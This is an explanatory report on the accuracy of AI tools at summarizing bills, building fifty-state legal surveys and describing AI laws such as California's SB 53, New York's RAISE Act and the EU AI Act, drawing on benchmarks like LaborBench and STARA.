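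People broadened conclusions much less than the models did. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries by the medical experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which digests new research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. The six newer models, tested in March 2025, also tended to do worse than the four older ones, although Claude models did comparatively well in both groups. This result is a reason to test newer models on this task, even though they are better at most others.

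Not all of this applies to bills. A change of tense is harmless because people normally summarize bills in the present tense. But the most common change in the study, from a statement about a specified quantity to one about a whole category, is serious in a law. For example, "landlords with ten or more units" becomes "landlords". Laws contain many such limits, and a model producing a smooth summary presumably drops them because they make sentences longer and duller.

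Summaries can also easily omit definitions, for the same reason. Plural Policy (2023), a company that sells software for tracking legislation, published an AI summary of an Arkansas bill that would require "social media companies" to check their users' ages. The summary reads well and covers parental consent and liability, but it leaves out which companies count as social media companies, which is the first thing a company would need to know.

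### When the bill shows only the changes

In Plural Policy's early tests, its policy experts also found that the model sometimes confused existing law with the changes a bill would make. Three of the bills it published as examples came from Minnesota, where a bill reprints the section it amends, with deleted words struck through and new words underlined. This formatting can disappear when software converts the bill to plain text. A sentence that raises the minimum wage may then read "an employer must pay at least $12 $15 an hour", which doesn't show which number is new. The model may also describe the whole section as a new requirement, even though most of it has been law for years.

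Giving the model only the changes doesn't solve this. Plural Policy notes that raising a minimum wage from $12 to $15 may change a single character, and a "5" in place of a "2" means nothing without the sentence around it. Federal bills often pose this problem because they consist of amending instructions. Suppose a bill reads: "Section 12(a) of the Clean Harbors Act is amended by striking '50' and inserting '15'." The numbers could be days, dollars, feet or employees. An accurate summary based on the bill alone could say only that 15 replaces 50. A model might instead write that the bill tightens a deadline. If the 50 was the number of workers that brings a company under the law, that summary would be wrong about what the bill does and whom it affects.

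Plural Policy reported that a different combination of models and instructions correctly identified most of the changes, but it gave no figures and was promoting its own product. The tests are also three years old. Better models will make fewer mistakes with the text they are given, but they will still need the statute.

### Political slant

Donfried named bias as one of the risks of using AI, and at the same hearing Representative Morgan Griffith worried about partisan answers from chatbots. There is little evidence on whether AI summaries of bills are biased. CRS graded objectivity but reported the result only as part of the combined figure.

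Slant is hard to grade because a summary can be slanted without containing a false sentence. A bill that shortens environmental reviews can be described as speeding up housing construction or as weakening environmental protection, and both may be true. A summary that mentions only one of them is slanted. Some of the slant may also come from the bill, since sponsors choose flattering titles. A summary that copies the sponsor's language accurately can still be one that the bill's opponents would reject. The Arkansas bill, for example, would create the "Social Media Safety Act", and Plural Policy's AI summary repeated the name.

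Researchers could separate a model's slant from the sponsor's by giving the model the same provision twice, once under a Democratic sponsor's name and once under a Republican's, and comparing the summaries. They could also test pairs of bills that do opposite things, such as raising and lowering the same tax, to see whether the model describes both in equally neutral terms.

### A worked example

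Here is an invented provision:

> A water supplier that serves 500 or more households shall test its water for lead at least once every year. A supplier may instead test once every three years if its two most recent tests found no lead. A supplier that knowingly fails to test is liable for a civil penalty of not more than $5,000. This section takes effect on January 1, 2028.

And here is a fluent summary of it:

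> This bill protects families from lead by requiring water suppliers to test their water every year. Suppliers that miss a test will pay a $5,000 fine.

| The summary | The provision | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "protects families from lead" | Requires tests, but doesn't require anyone to remove lead | Slant, and an effect that the text doesn't promise |
| "water suppliers" | Only those with 500 or more households | Broadened claim |
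| "every year" | Every three years after two tests that found no lead | Lost exception |
| "that miss a test" | Only those that knowingly fail to test | Lost condition |
| "will pay a $5,000 fine" | Up to $5,000 | Maximum presented as a fixed amount |
| No date | January 1, 2028 | Omission |

Whether to include the date is a matter of judgment, since a short summary has to leave something out, but the other errors are clear mistakes. After reading this summary, a town that supplies 200 households might lobby against a bill that doesn't apply to it. Readers would have no reason to be suspicious, because the subject, the yearly test and the $5,000 all come from the bill's text.

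An accurate summary of this bill is only slightly longer, at 43 words instead of 26: "The bill requires water suppliers serving 500 or more households to test for lead every year, or every three years if their last two tests found none. Knowingly failing to test carries a penalty of up to $5,000. The rules start in 2028."

### Why word-overlap scores miss these errors

Having experts read thousands of summaries is slow, so researchers often use an automatic score instead. The most common is ROUGE, which compares a model's summary with one that a person wrote and measures how many words they share. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. As an F1 score, it is

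$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the model's summary} + \text{words in the human summary}}$$

Suppose an analyst summarizes the first sentence of the water provision in 17 words: "The bill requires water suppliers that serve 500 or more households to test for lead every year." Three models then produce the summaries below.

| Model's summary | Correct? | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
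|---|---|---|---|
| The bill requires water suppliers that serve 500 or fewer households to test for lead every year. | No, it reverses the threshold | 16 | 0.94 |
| The bill requires water suppliers to test for lead every year. | No, it drops the threshold | 11 | 0.79 |
| Under this measure, utilities with at least 500 customer households must check annually for lead. | Yes | 4 | 0.25 |

The correct summary gets by far the lowest score. "Fewer" is one word out of 17, and ROUGE gives it the same weight as "the". Versions of ROUGE that reward matching word order have the same problem. When the score counts pairs of neighboring words, the reversed summary gets 0.88 and the correct one gets 0.07. These sentences are deliberately extreme. Over thousands of summaries, a very low ROUGE score probably indicates a bad model, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the thresholds and exceptions are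 right.

The score also depends on what the human writer chose to include. A model that mentions an exception missing from CRS's short first summary loses points for it, even if the exception is what a reader most needs to know.

Another option is to check individual claims. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* describes a benchmark built from claims that are either faithful to a source report or not. A grader could do the same for bills, splitting the fluent summary of the water provision into its claims and finding that the text doesn't support "water suppliers" without the threshold. But this measures only precision. The summary contains no claim about the three-year schedule, so checking its claims wouldn't directly reveal the omission. To measure recall, the grader has to list the bill's thresholds, exceptions, penalties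 and dates, and look for each one in the summary.

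## How accurate are AI comparisons of laws across jurisdictions?

Lobbyists and legislative staff often want to know which states already have a law like the one they are proposing. In a study published in March 2026, Westlaw's AI survey tool got 58 percent of such yes-or-no questions right, about what it would have scored by answering "no" every time. Lexis+ AI got 64 percent. STARA, a system that Stanford researchers designed for this task, got 83 percent, or 92 percent after the researchers corrected what they judged to be mistakes in the official answers. The controlled benchmark covered only unemployment insurance, so the results may not hold for other areas of law.

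### Why fifty states are harder than one bill

Someone filling in a statutory survey has to find the right provision in each state, along with the definitions that control its terms and the exceptions that limit it, whereas someone summarizing a bill already has the text. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, collected the statutes of all fifty states and counted about 1.8 million sections, an average of 36,000 per state. Searching for a common phrase isn't enough to find the right provisions because states use different names for the same thing. Kansas puts its unemployment insurance rules in an "Employment Security Act", while Florida calls the program "Reemployment Assistance".

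Small error rates add up across fifty states. A tool that is right about 95 percent of states will typically get two or three wrong and, if its errors are independent, will produce a table with no errors only 8 percent of the time. At 83 percent accuracy, it will typically get eight or nine wrong.

In a table comparing state laws, the hardest cells to check are those that report a state has no such law. A reader can check a "yes" by opening the section it cites, but only a complete search can justify a "no", because the law may be in a passage the tool didn't read.

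The search also has to cover the right kind of law. In UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026), a librarian asked for a fifty-state survey on intentional infliction of emotional distress, a claim that lets people sue over outrageous conduct. A new survey feature in Lexis's Protégé reported "no statutes or regulations identified" for most states. Westlaw's AI tool returned results for more states but omitted Mississippi, which Protégé included. Westlaw's older survey tool, which relies on index tags instead of generative AI, returned results for all fifty. This was a single broad prompt, and more results aren't necessarily better. Courts created this claim in most states, so Protégé may often have been correct that there was no statute, but a lobbyist who copied that into a table as "no law" would be wrong.

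Some tools rely on an existing survey of the laws instead of searching for each one. On the only fifty-state question in Vals AI's 2025 test, Alexi summarized a secondary source without trying to find each state's law, and Counsel Stack timed out. ChatGPT and the human lawyers gave substantively correct answers but relied on a handful of public sources. Relying on a survey works if a good, current one exists, which is unlikely for a new policy idea.

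### A benchmark made from government tables

Unemployment insurance is a good test because every state has a program within the same federal framework, but the details differ. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months updating a 200-page set of tables that compares the state programs. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into a benchmark called LaborBench.

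Many of the tables list only the states that have some feature, such as a definition of "employer" that differs from the federal one. For those tables, the researchers asked about every state and treated a listed state as a "yes" and an unlisted one as a "no". This is a reasonable way to make questions, but any state the lawyers forgot to list has an incorrect "no" in the answer key.

Hariri and Ho tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3, all from 2024 and several of them small, cheap models. Three of the models also answered without documents, and they averaged 54 percent. The average rose to 66 percent with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplied the full sections behind the five most relevant passages. In a hand-checked sample of 30 answers, the five sections included the right one 93 percent of the time, but the model cited it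 only 73 percent of the time. In one answer, Gemini correctly read Colorado's threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days, but misread the nearly identical federal threshold as 20 weeks and reported a difference that doesn't exist.

The March 2026 study tested STARA and the survey tools from Westlaw and Lexis on 1,647 of these yes-or-no questions, covering forty topics. Research products from the same two publishers had hallucinated in the earlier test by Magesh and colleagues.

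| System | Accuracy | How it tended to err |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | Too many yeses, including 596 that the official tables don't support |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | Too many noes; it found only 29% of the true yeses |
| Standard RAG | 66% | Too many yeses; 81% recall but 57% precision |
| STARA | 83% | More balanced, with 181 yeses that the tables don't support |

The study's text and results table give different figures for standard RAG and for models without documents. For example, the figure for RAG in the abstract is 70 percent. The row above uses the figure from the results table, which matches the average of all the RAG set-ups Hariri and Ho tried. Their best RAG set-up reached 72 percent, so STARA's lead is about 11 points over that set-up and 17 over the average.

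The official answers also reflect the law only as of a certain date. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of State Unemployment Laws 2022* (2022), the edition before the one in LaborBench, covers laws enacted as of January 1 of that year. A commercial tool that searches the current code could lose points for correctly reporting a law that a state passed after the tables came out.

### Why a tool that always says yes can score well

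Lexis+ AI had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.29, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.69 \times 0.29}{0.69 + 0.29} \approx 0.41$$

To judge that number, it helps to know how many of the correct answers are yes. Call the share *y*. Lexis+ AI missed 71 percent of the true yeses, which is 0.71*y* of all answers. For every 69 correct yeses it also gave 31 false ones, which adds 0.29*y* × 31/69, or about 0.13*y*. It was wrong on 36 percent of the questions in total, so

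$$0.71y + 0.13y \approx 0.36, \qquad y \approx 0.43$$

Now imagine a tool that answers "yes" to everything without reading any law. Its recall is perfect and its precision is 0.43, so its F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.43 \times 1}{0.43 + 1} \approx 0.60$$

Always answering "yes" would easily beat Lexis+ AI on F1 and score not far below the 0.67 for standard RAG. F1 gives no credit for correctly saying that a state lacks a law, so it favors indiscriminate tools over cautious ones. Westlaw AI answered "yes" so often that it can have gained little, if anything, over this strategy. Accuracy has the opposite bias here, since a tool that always answered "no" would be 57 percent accurate but have an F1 of zero.

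The type of error matters more to users than either score. A list from Lexis+ AI would probably omit most of the states that have the law, but about two-thirds of the states it included would be correct. A list from Westlaw AI would include most of the correct states along with many wrong ones, which a reader could remove by checking each citation.

### How STARA works

*What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, describes in detail the design of the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). The design starts from the observation that parts of a statute often make no sense alone.

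Software first splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units and records each unit's place in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then merges or divides these units into pieces of about 1,000 words. In the researchers' experiments, pieces under 100 words often lacked context, and pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for the model.

Next, the system attaches what a reader would need to understand each piece: its headings, the definitions that apply to it, the opening words of any sentence it belongs to, and later text that changes its meaning. For example, one item in the US Code reads, in part, "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved". This fragment requires nothing by itself, but the opening words of its paragraph require the President to send Congress a reorganization plan covering the listed items. Anyone compiling a list of reports that Congress requires would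 need those words. An ordinary retrieval system supplied the neighboring items instead.

The user then describes what counts as a match and can add examples. A language model rewrites the description as step-by-step criteria. A keyword filter saves money by narrowing the code to several thousand candidates, but the user can turn it off and search everything. Finally, a language model reads every candidate, decides whether it meets the criteria, explains why, and extracts details such as a penalty. For this last step, the original version used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024.

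A "no" from STARA is more reliable than one from a system that reads five passages, because STARA reads every candidate section. This also makes it slow. In the LaborBench test, one question took about 3.3 hours for fifty states, or 50 minutes when several searches ran at once. A "no" can still be wrong, because the model reads only the sections that pass STARA's filters. STARA missed 69 provisions in that test, 24 of them on two questions, about part-time job searches and nonprofit employers. States word these rules in many ways, and the filters sometimes removed the relevant section. STARA also searched only statutes, while the Labor Department's tables include rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada set by regulation or policy.

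Surani and colleagues measured how much each addition helped by having the system list federal crimes:

| What the model received | Precision | Recall | Offense and penalty fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare text | 0.58 | 0.990 | 28% |
| Better instructions and examples | 0.76 | 0.987 | 32% |
| Opening words and later text as well | 0.96 | 0.984 | 70% |
| Headings, definitions and cross-references as well | 0.98 | 0.998 | 76% |

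Even with bare text, the model found nearly every crime, but it also included many provisions that weren't crimes, such as civil fines. Listing which states ban something is easier than also giving the penalty, and the full system still got about a quarter of those details wrong or incomplete (last column).

### STARA's earlier tests

Before LaborBench, Surani and colleagues compared STARA with three lists that people had compiled.

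| Task | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

These scores are much higher than the 83 percent on LaborBench, probably in part because the tasks were easier. Each task involved finding every example of a single thing in one body of law, while LaborBench has forty different questions about fifty codes. The scores are also too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The researchers estimated precision by checking 50 results per task, so 0.98 means they found one error, and the true figure could plausibly be around 0.90. They measured recall against lists whose compilers had also used keyword searches, so STARA and the compilers may have missed the same unusual provisions.

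The same paper includes an earlier result for Westlaw's AI survey tool. In the best of three attempts to list all federal crimes, the tool found 7 percent of the known ones, and about 42 percent of what it returned was correct. It also returned 121 provisions of the US Code that do not exist. The tool is designed to compare jurisdictions, so a request for every crime in one very large code may show it at its worst, but it is still alarming for a legal database to return nonexistent statutes.

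San Francisco used STARA to find the reports that city law required officials to write. It found 528, according to *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025). The city attorney's office then asked departments which reports still served a purpose, and proposed deleting or merging 36 percent of those it could amend.

### What the wrong answers looked like

One LaborBench question asked whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps by deducting money from a person's unemployment benefits. Westlaw AI wrongly said yes for 20 states. For Alaska, it cited four real provisions, covering child support, agreements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and collection within the food stamp program. None of them allows the deduction. This kind of misgrounding takes a long time to check because the reader has to open all four laws. Lexis+ AI named only three states,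 all correctly, and missed many others. STARA made one false claim, treating a Michigan law about sharing information with the US Department of Agriculture as permission to deduct money.

Some errors were rules that did not appear in the cited section at all, rather than misreadings of it. One question was whether employers can make voluntary payments to lower their unemployment tax rate. Westlaw AI's answer for Tennessee was that they can, within 120 days of the start of the rate year, and that the payments are nonrefundable. The section it cited doesn't mention voluntary payments and contains no deadline or refund rule.

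STARA often mishandled outdated law that remains in the code. Indiana's statutes still contain a formula that applies only to claims filed before July 2012, and STARA reported it as one of the state's methods. The question hadn't said whether to include expired rules. A person would probably leave them out, but a model needs to be told. A reliable dataset of laws depends on well-designed questions and fixed rules for coding the answers, according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing in Legal Epidemiology Studies*, a paper on turning laws into data for public health research. If a question is vague, its interpretation will vary slightly from state to state, even if every answer is defensible.

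The number of states in a request also affected Lexis+ AI's answers. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all of them, 12 of 24 answers changed, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 percent. Westlaw AI answered yes to all 24 questions both times and was wrong on seven.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to Westlaw. Its tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut explanations that STARA and Lexis+ AI received in full. On farm labor, the full version ran to more than 1,500 characters and defined "farm". In another example in the study's appendix, the question for the other tools is whether a state has specific rules on alcohol and drugs, while the question for Westlaw is whether employers before the most recent one count when a worker commits gross misconduct. This may be a mix-up in the appendix rather than in the test.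 The researchers also gave STARA keyword filters tailored to each group of questions, which someone who buys a survey tool doesn't get. The 300-character limit, however, also applies to Westlaw's customers.

### When the official answer is wrong

The researchers checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives against the state codes and concluded that 135 were correct and that the Labor Department's lawyers had left those provisions out. For example, the official table lists financial hardship as California's only ground for forgiving overpaid benefits, but the state's code also allows it when repayment would be unfair or when an employer pressured the worker. For Michigan, the researchers found nine omissions in 31 questions.

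Crediting STARA with these answers raised its accuracy from 83 to 92 percent. Both figures are approximate, since the study's error counts would give about 85 and 93 percent. The 92 percent figure may also be too high. The researchers rechecked only the cases in which STARA disagreed with the table, so STARA still got credit when both had missed a law. Some of the researchers had also helped build STARA, and an unemployment lawyer with no connection to it might have sided with the Labor Department more often.

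The question about self-employment programs, which let unemployed people collect benefits while they start a business, leaves much room for disagreement. STARA named nine states from the official list and five others: California, Maryland, Minnesota, Vermont and Washington. The researchers counted all five as omissions by the lawyers. But *The Self-Employment Assistance (SEA) Program*, from the Congressional Research Service, listed eight states with active programs as of 2022, none of them among the five. A state can authorize a program and never run it. If the lawyers meant to list working programs, they may have been right to leave these states out, and their list would be more useful to a legislator looking for a program to copy.

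The researchers did not apply the same correction to the commercial tools. They checked those tools' apparent false positives on only three questions, and found that Lexis+ AI had been right in 3 of 8 cases and Westlaw AI in 5 of 47. STARA's corrected 92 percent is therefore not comparable with Lexis+ AI's 64 percent and Westlaw AI's 58 percent. But STARA would still lead even if all 135 corrections had gone in Westlaw AI's favor. Westlaw AI's accuracy would have risen by about eight points, to 66 percent, which is still far below STARA's uncorrected score.

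The omissions are less surprising given how badly earlier counts went. In 1982 the Justice Department tried to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only estimate that there were about 3,000. When Surani and colleagues asked two San Francisco employees to look for commissions in part of the city's code, one found 21 of the 35 known ones in about two hours and the other found 30. People who compile surveys get tired, overlook odd wording, and rarely have time to read everything twice. A legislative office that checks an AI table against a published survey should read the statute wherever the two disagree, since either could be wrong.

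### Newer models

STARA's published scores and the RAG results don't include the models that offices were using at the end of 2026. The closest recent evidence is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 research questions written by lawyers. The models had web search and a case-law database. The benchmark doesn't test fifty-state surveys, and its grading is much stricter than checking a yes or no, because an answer failed if it missed a single required point or had one bad citation.

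Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9 percent of its answers fully correct, although it earned 85 percent of the available partial credit. Across all the models, 20 percent of answers were fully correct when a question required reconciling several authorities, compared with 30 percent for other questions. Surveying state laws takes some of the same skill, because a state's rule may be split between a statute, a regulation and a definition elsewhere. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 answered only 8.7 percent of the questions fully correctly. A newer model may well do better than the ones in LaborBench, but a fifty-state table that a chatbot writes from memory is still unlikely to be reliable.

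## Why are laws about AI easy for models to get wrong?

Laws about AI are recent, and what they cover depends on technical definitions and numerical thresholds. Legislatures also keep changing them after adoption, so a model can accurately describe a version that never took effect. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), eight AI systems fully answered between 63 and 90 percent of questions about the European Union's AI Act. This test and the others below are controlled benchmarks. Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately models summarize or compare AI statutes.

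### Learning about a law before it is final

People write about a bill for months or years before it passes, so a model's training data may contain far more about the proposal than about the law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted a much-changed text in 2024. Article 52 of the proposal required chatbots to tell people they were dealing with a machine. In the final Act, that duty is in Article 50, and Article 52 sets out a procedure for the most capable general-purpose models. A model that learned the proposal will give the wrong answer about Article 52. People also mix up the two texts. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models judge compliance with the Act, links its reference for the Act to the 2021 proposal.

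California's law has a similar history. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on the most powerful AI models. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, later introduced SB 53, which an analysis by the California State Assembly called "much narrower than its predecessor". According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the amendments that turned SB 53 into the present Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act date from September 5, 2025, just 24 days before the governor signed it. A model whose training ended that August would have been trained only on an earlier draft.

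### California and New York compared

New York's RAISE Act changed after the governor signed it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced much of the act's text with text from California's AI law.

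Between December and March, the statute differed from the law the governor had announced. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* warned that the agreed changes were not yet in the enacted text. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* described the toned-down version as the final text Hochul had approved. A model given the official statute in January would have accurately reported rules that were about to change, and one relying on the news would have reported rules that weren't yet law.

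In late 2026, the two laws compare as follows:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
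| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The California column follows the enacted statute, Chapter 138 of 2025. New York's thresholds and deadline follow the codified law as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The amounts of its fines come from Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

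Even this table leaves out that California's reporting deadline drops from 15 days to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also doesn't show which developers have which duties. In New York, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, but only the large ones must register with the state and publish a safety framework.

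An answer based on an old version of a law or a news article could get most of the rows in the table below wrong. As first passed, RAISE applied only where computing costs exceeded $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The table also draws on JD Supra's legal article *From Transparency to Oversight*; a summary of SB 53 by the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute; and Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), whose byline credits Claude Sonnet 4.6.

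| Basis of the answer | What the answer would say | Law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE as first passed | A developer's computing costs decide whether the law covers it | Revenue decides which developers have the full duties |
| RAISE as first passed | Fines reach $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| JD Supra | RAISE takes effect on July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
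| JD Supra | RAISE requires audits | The final act has no third-party audit requirement |
| United States Studies Centre | SB 53 fines reach $10 million for repeated violations | $1 million per violation |
| Machine Herald | The March 2026 amendment turned RAISE into binding law | Hochul had signed RAISE into law in December 2025 |

The old version of RAISE also had a 72-hour reporting deadline. Someone who checked only that figure would find it correct and might trust the rest.

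The change from cost to revenue affects which duties a company has. The first version of RAISE would have given the full set of duties to a start-up with $50 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the final version, the start-up must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The first version would not have covered a company with $2 billion in revenue that trained the same model for $80 million, but the final version gives that company every duty.

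### The EU's changing dates

The original AI Act set two main starting dates for its rules on high-risk systems: August 2, 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) correctly gave that range in March 2026. The AI Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), which amended the Act, entered into force on July 27, six days before the first date. Virgolin and colleagues note that the amendment set new deadlines and added prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" systems, which produce fake nude images of people.

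According to Reglynn, which sells compliance assessments, the Omnibus deferred the high-risk duties to December 2027, while the duties to disclose chatbots and label AI-generated content still applied from August 2, 2026. Reglynn gives one new date for the high-risk duties, but the original law had two, so a company that puts AI in regulated products would need to check the regulation for its own date.

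A model can now date the EU AI Act's obligations too early or too late. If it is working only from the 2024 text, it will present the high-risk rules as already applying. If it is working from the headline that the EU delayed the Act, it may give a company running a chatbot until the end of 2027 to comply, although the company's duty has already begun.

### Thresholds and definitions

Both state laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the whole of training, but chip makers advertise operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about 116 days to reach the threshold. A model that adds "per second" to the threshold makes it a measure of hardware speed instead of the total computing used in training. Software that strips formatting can cause a worse error by removing the superscript, which turns 10²⁶ into 1026.

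The EU's threshold is ten times lower and works differently. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. In California and New York, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model below it isn't a frontier model. A comparison that lists only the two numbers leaves out this difference. California also counts the computing that a developer uses to modify an existing model, which the phrase "trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" doesn't make clear.

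Definitions of incidents contain limits that summaries tend to drop. Under RAISE, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A summary saying that developers must report stolen weights within 72 hours would wrongly include thefts that hurt nobody.

### Tests of knowing the law

Virgolin and colleagues wrote 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act and listed up to five points that each answer had to contain. GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers contained them, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judgments sampled. The researchers tested five purpose-built assistants and, for comparison, three general systems. The German company regenold ran and funded the test. The table shows six of the eight systems.

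| System | Answers with every required point | Expected references found, to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieval | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89% | 90% |
| Pharos Labs | 89% | 94% |
| Unnamed search product from early 2025 | 71% | 54% |
| Anonymous university entry | 63% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 with an ordinary retrieval system answered about as well as the best specialized product, but the specialized products were better at citing the right paragraph. The early-2025 product found the right article 83 percent of the time, but the right paragraph only 54 percent of the time. Almost every answer sounded professional, including those from the weakest system, so users could not tell from the tone when an answer was wrong.

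In a second round, a simulated user had a longer conversation with each system, then told it that its answer might contain hallucinations. GPT-5.5 with web search fell from 89 to 85 percent, but the early-2025 product improved from 71 to 77 percent. Challenging an answer seems to help when the answer was poor, but the user usually can't know whether it was.

Some of the failures are debatable. Systems most often failed a question about whether an AI tool that only structures or deduplicates information for a listed high-risk use is itself high-risk. The correct answer, according to the answer key, was a clear no, but most systems answered "not necessarily". That seems like the better answer, because the exemption for narrow tasks doesn't apply if the tool profiles people, a point included in the researchers' own sample conversation. The researchers concede that this result may partly reflect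 the annotator's preference. A second question had the same problem, so together the two could have lowered a system's score by about two percentage points.

Other failures were more serious. One question described a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. Under the Act, the contractor is both a provider and a deployer, with two sets of duties. Answers failed to cover both in 39 of 48 judgments. The grading could also miss errors, because an answer with every required point lost no correctness marks for adding a false one.

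*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 questions about AI policy around the world. A small Mistral model scored 0.58 out of 1 for accuracy without documents and between 0.56 and 0.61 when it could search an archive of 947 AI laws and policies. GPT-5.4 scored 0.78 without search. When the archive lacked a recent law, the search often returned an older, related one, and the small model answered confidently from that. It also sometimes attributed one country's rules to another, because AI policies share wording.

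### Tests of applying the law

A company also needs to know whether its own system complies. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some with deliberate violations. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for its probability of complying with one article of the AI Act. Ten models then did the same, with the article's text supplied. The researchers measured agreement with the experts' median score by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

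$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between model and experts}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}$$

Perfect agreement with the experts is 1, and the agreement expected by chance is 0. The models ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weaker models tended to be lenient. o3 mini rated 54 percent of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 percent lower, and overrating is the more dangerous error for a company relying on the model.

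These scores measure agreement with experts who often disagreed among themselves. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.65 on a different scale, and they gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. The results don't show that Gemini was more reliable than a lawyer, because a median reduces the effect of individual quirks. Each model was also given the relevant article, so the test didn't measure whether it could work out which rules apply.

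Davvetas and colleagues tested part of that step. They used a language model to write 339 short scenarios, each meant to fit one of four risk levels, and then had Mistral Small 3.2 sort them using retrieved articles.

| Intended risk level | Scenarios | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| High | 86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
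| Minimal | 99 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.45 |

The model put about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems in a higher category. A business that followed the model's advice would often prepare for duties it doesn't have. But the Act doesn't define "limited" or "minimal" risk, and the intended labels came from instructions given to a model rather than from lawyers who judged each case. Some of the low scores are therefore due to categories that the researchers had to construct themselves.

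### Comparing AI laws across countries

*Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) comes closest to testing how well models compare AI laws. Its system searched 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions and used GPT-4o to answer 50 questions, half of them comparisons. Automatic relevance scores averaged 0.92 for questions about one jurisdiction or body and 0.75 for comparisons. Comparisons scored lower mainly because the search sometimes found documents for only one side. The retrieved passages supported about the same share of claims for both types of question (0.86 and 0.88).

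Ford and colleagues point out that these scores don't measure legal correctness. In one sample answer, the system compared Britain's approach with Canada's "emerging" framework, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That was a 2022 bill that died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. The answer still scored 0.97 for relevance and 0.8 for support because it addressed the question and mostly matched the document, and neither score depends on whether the document is law.

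### What the current text fixes

Supplying the current statute should remove most errors that come from remembering an old version, but no published test has measured the effect well. Virgolin and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5 without documents. The small model used by Mathur and colleagues gained at most two or three points from retrieval, but the archive it searched lacked some of the laws in question.

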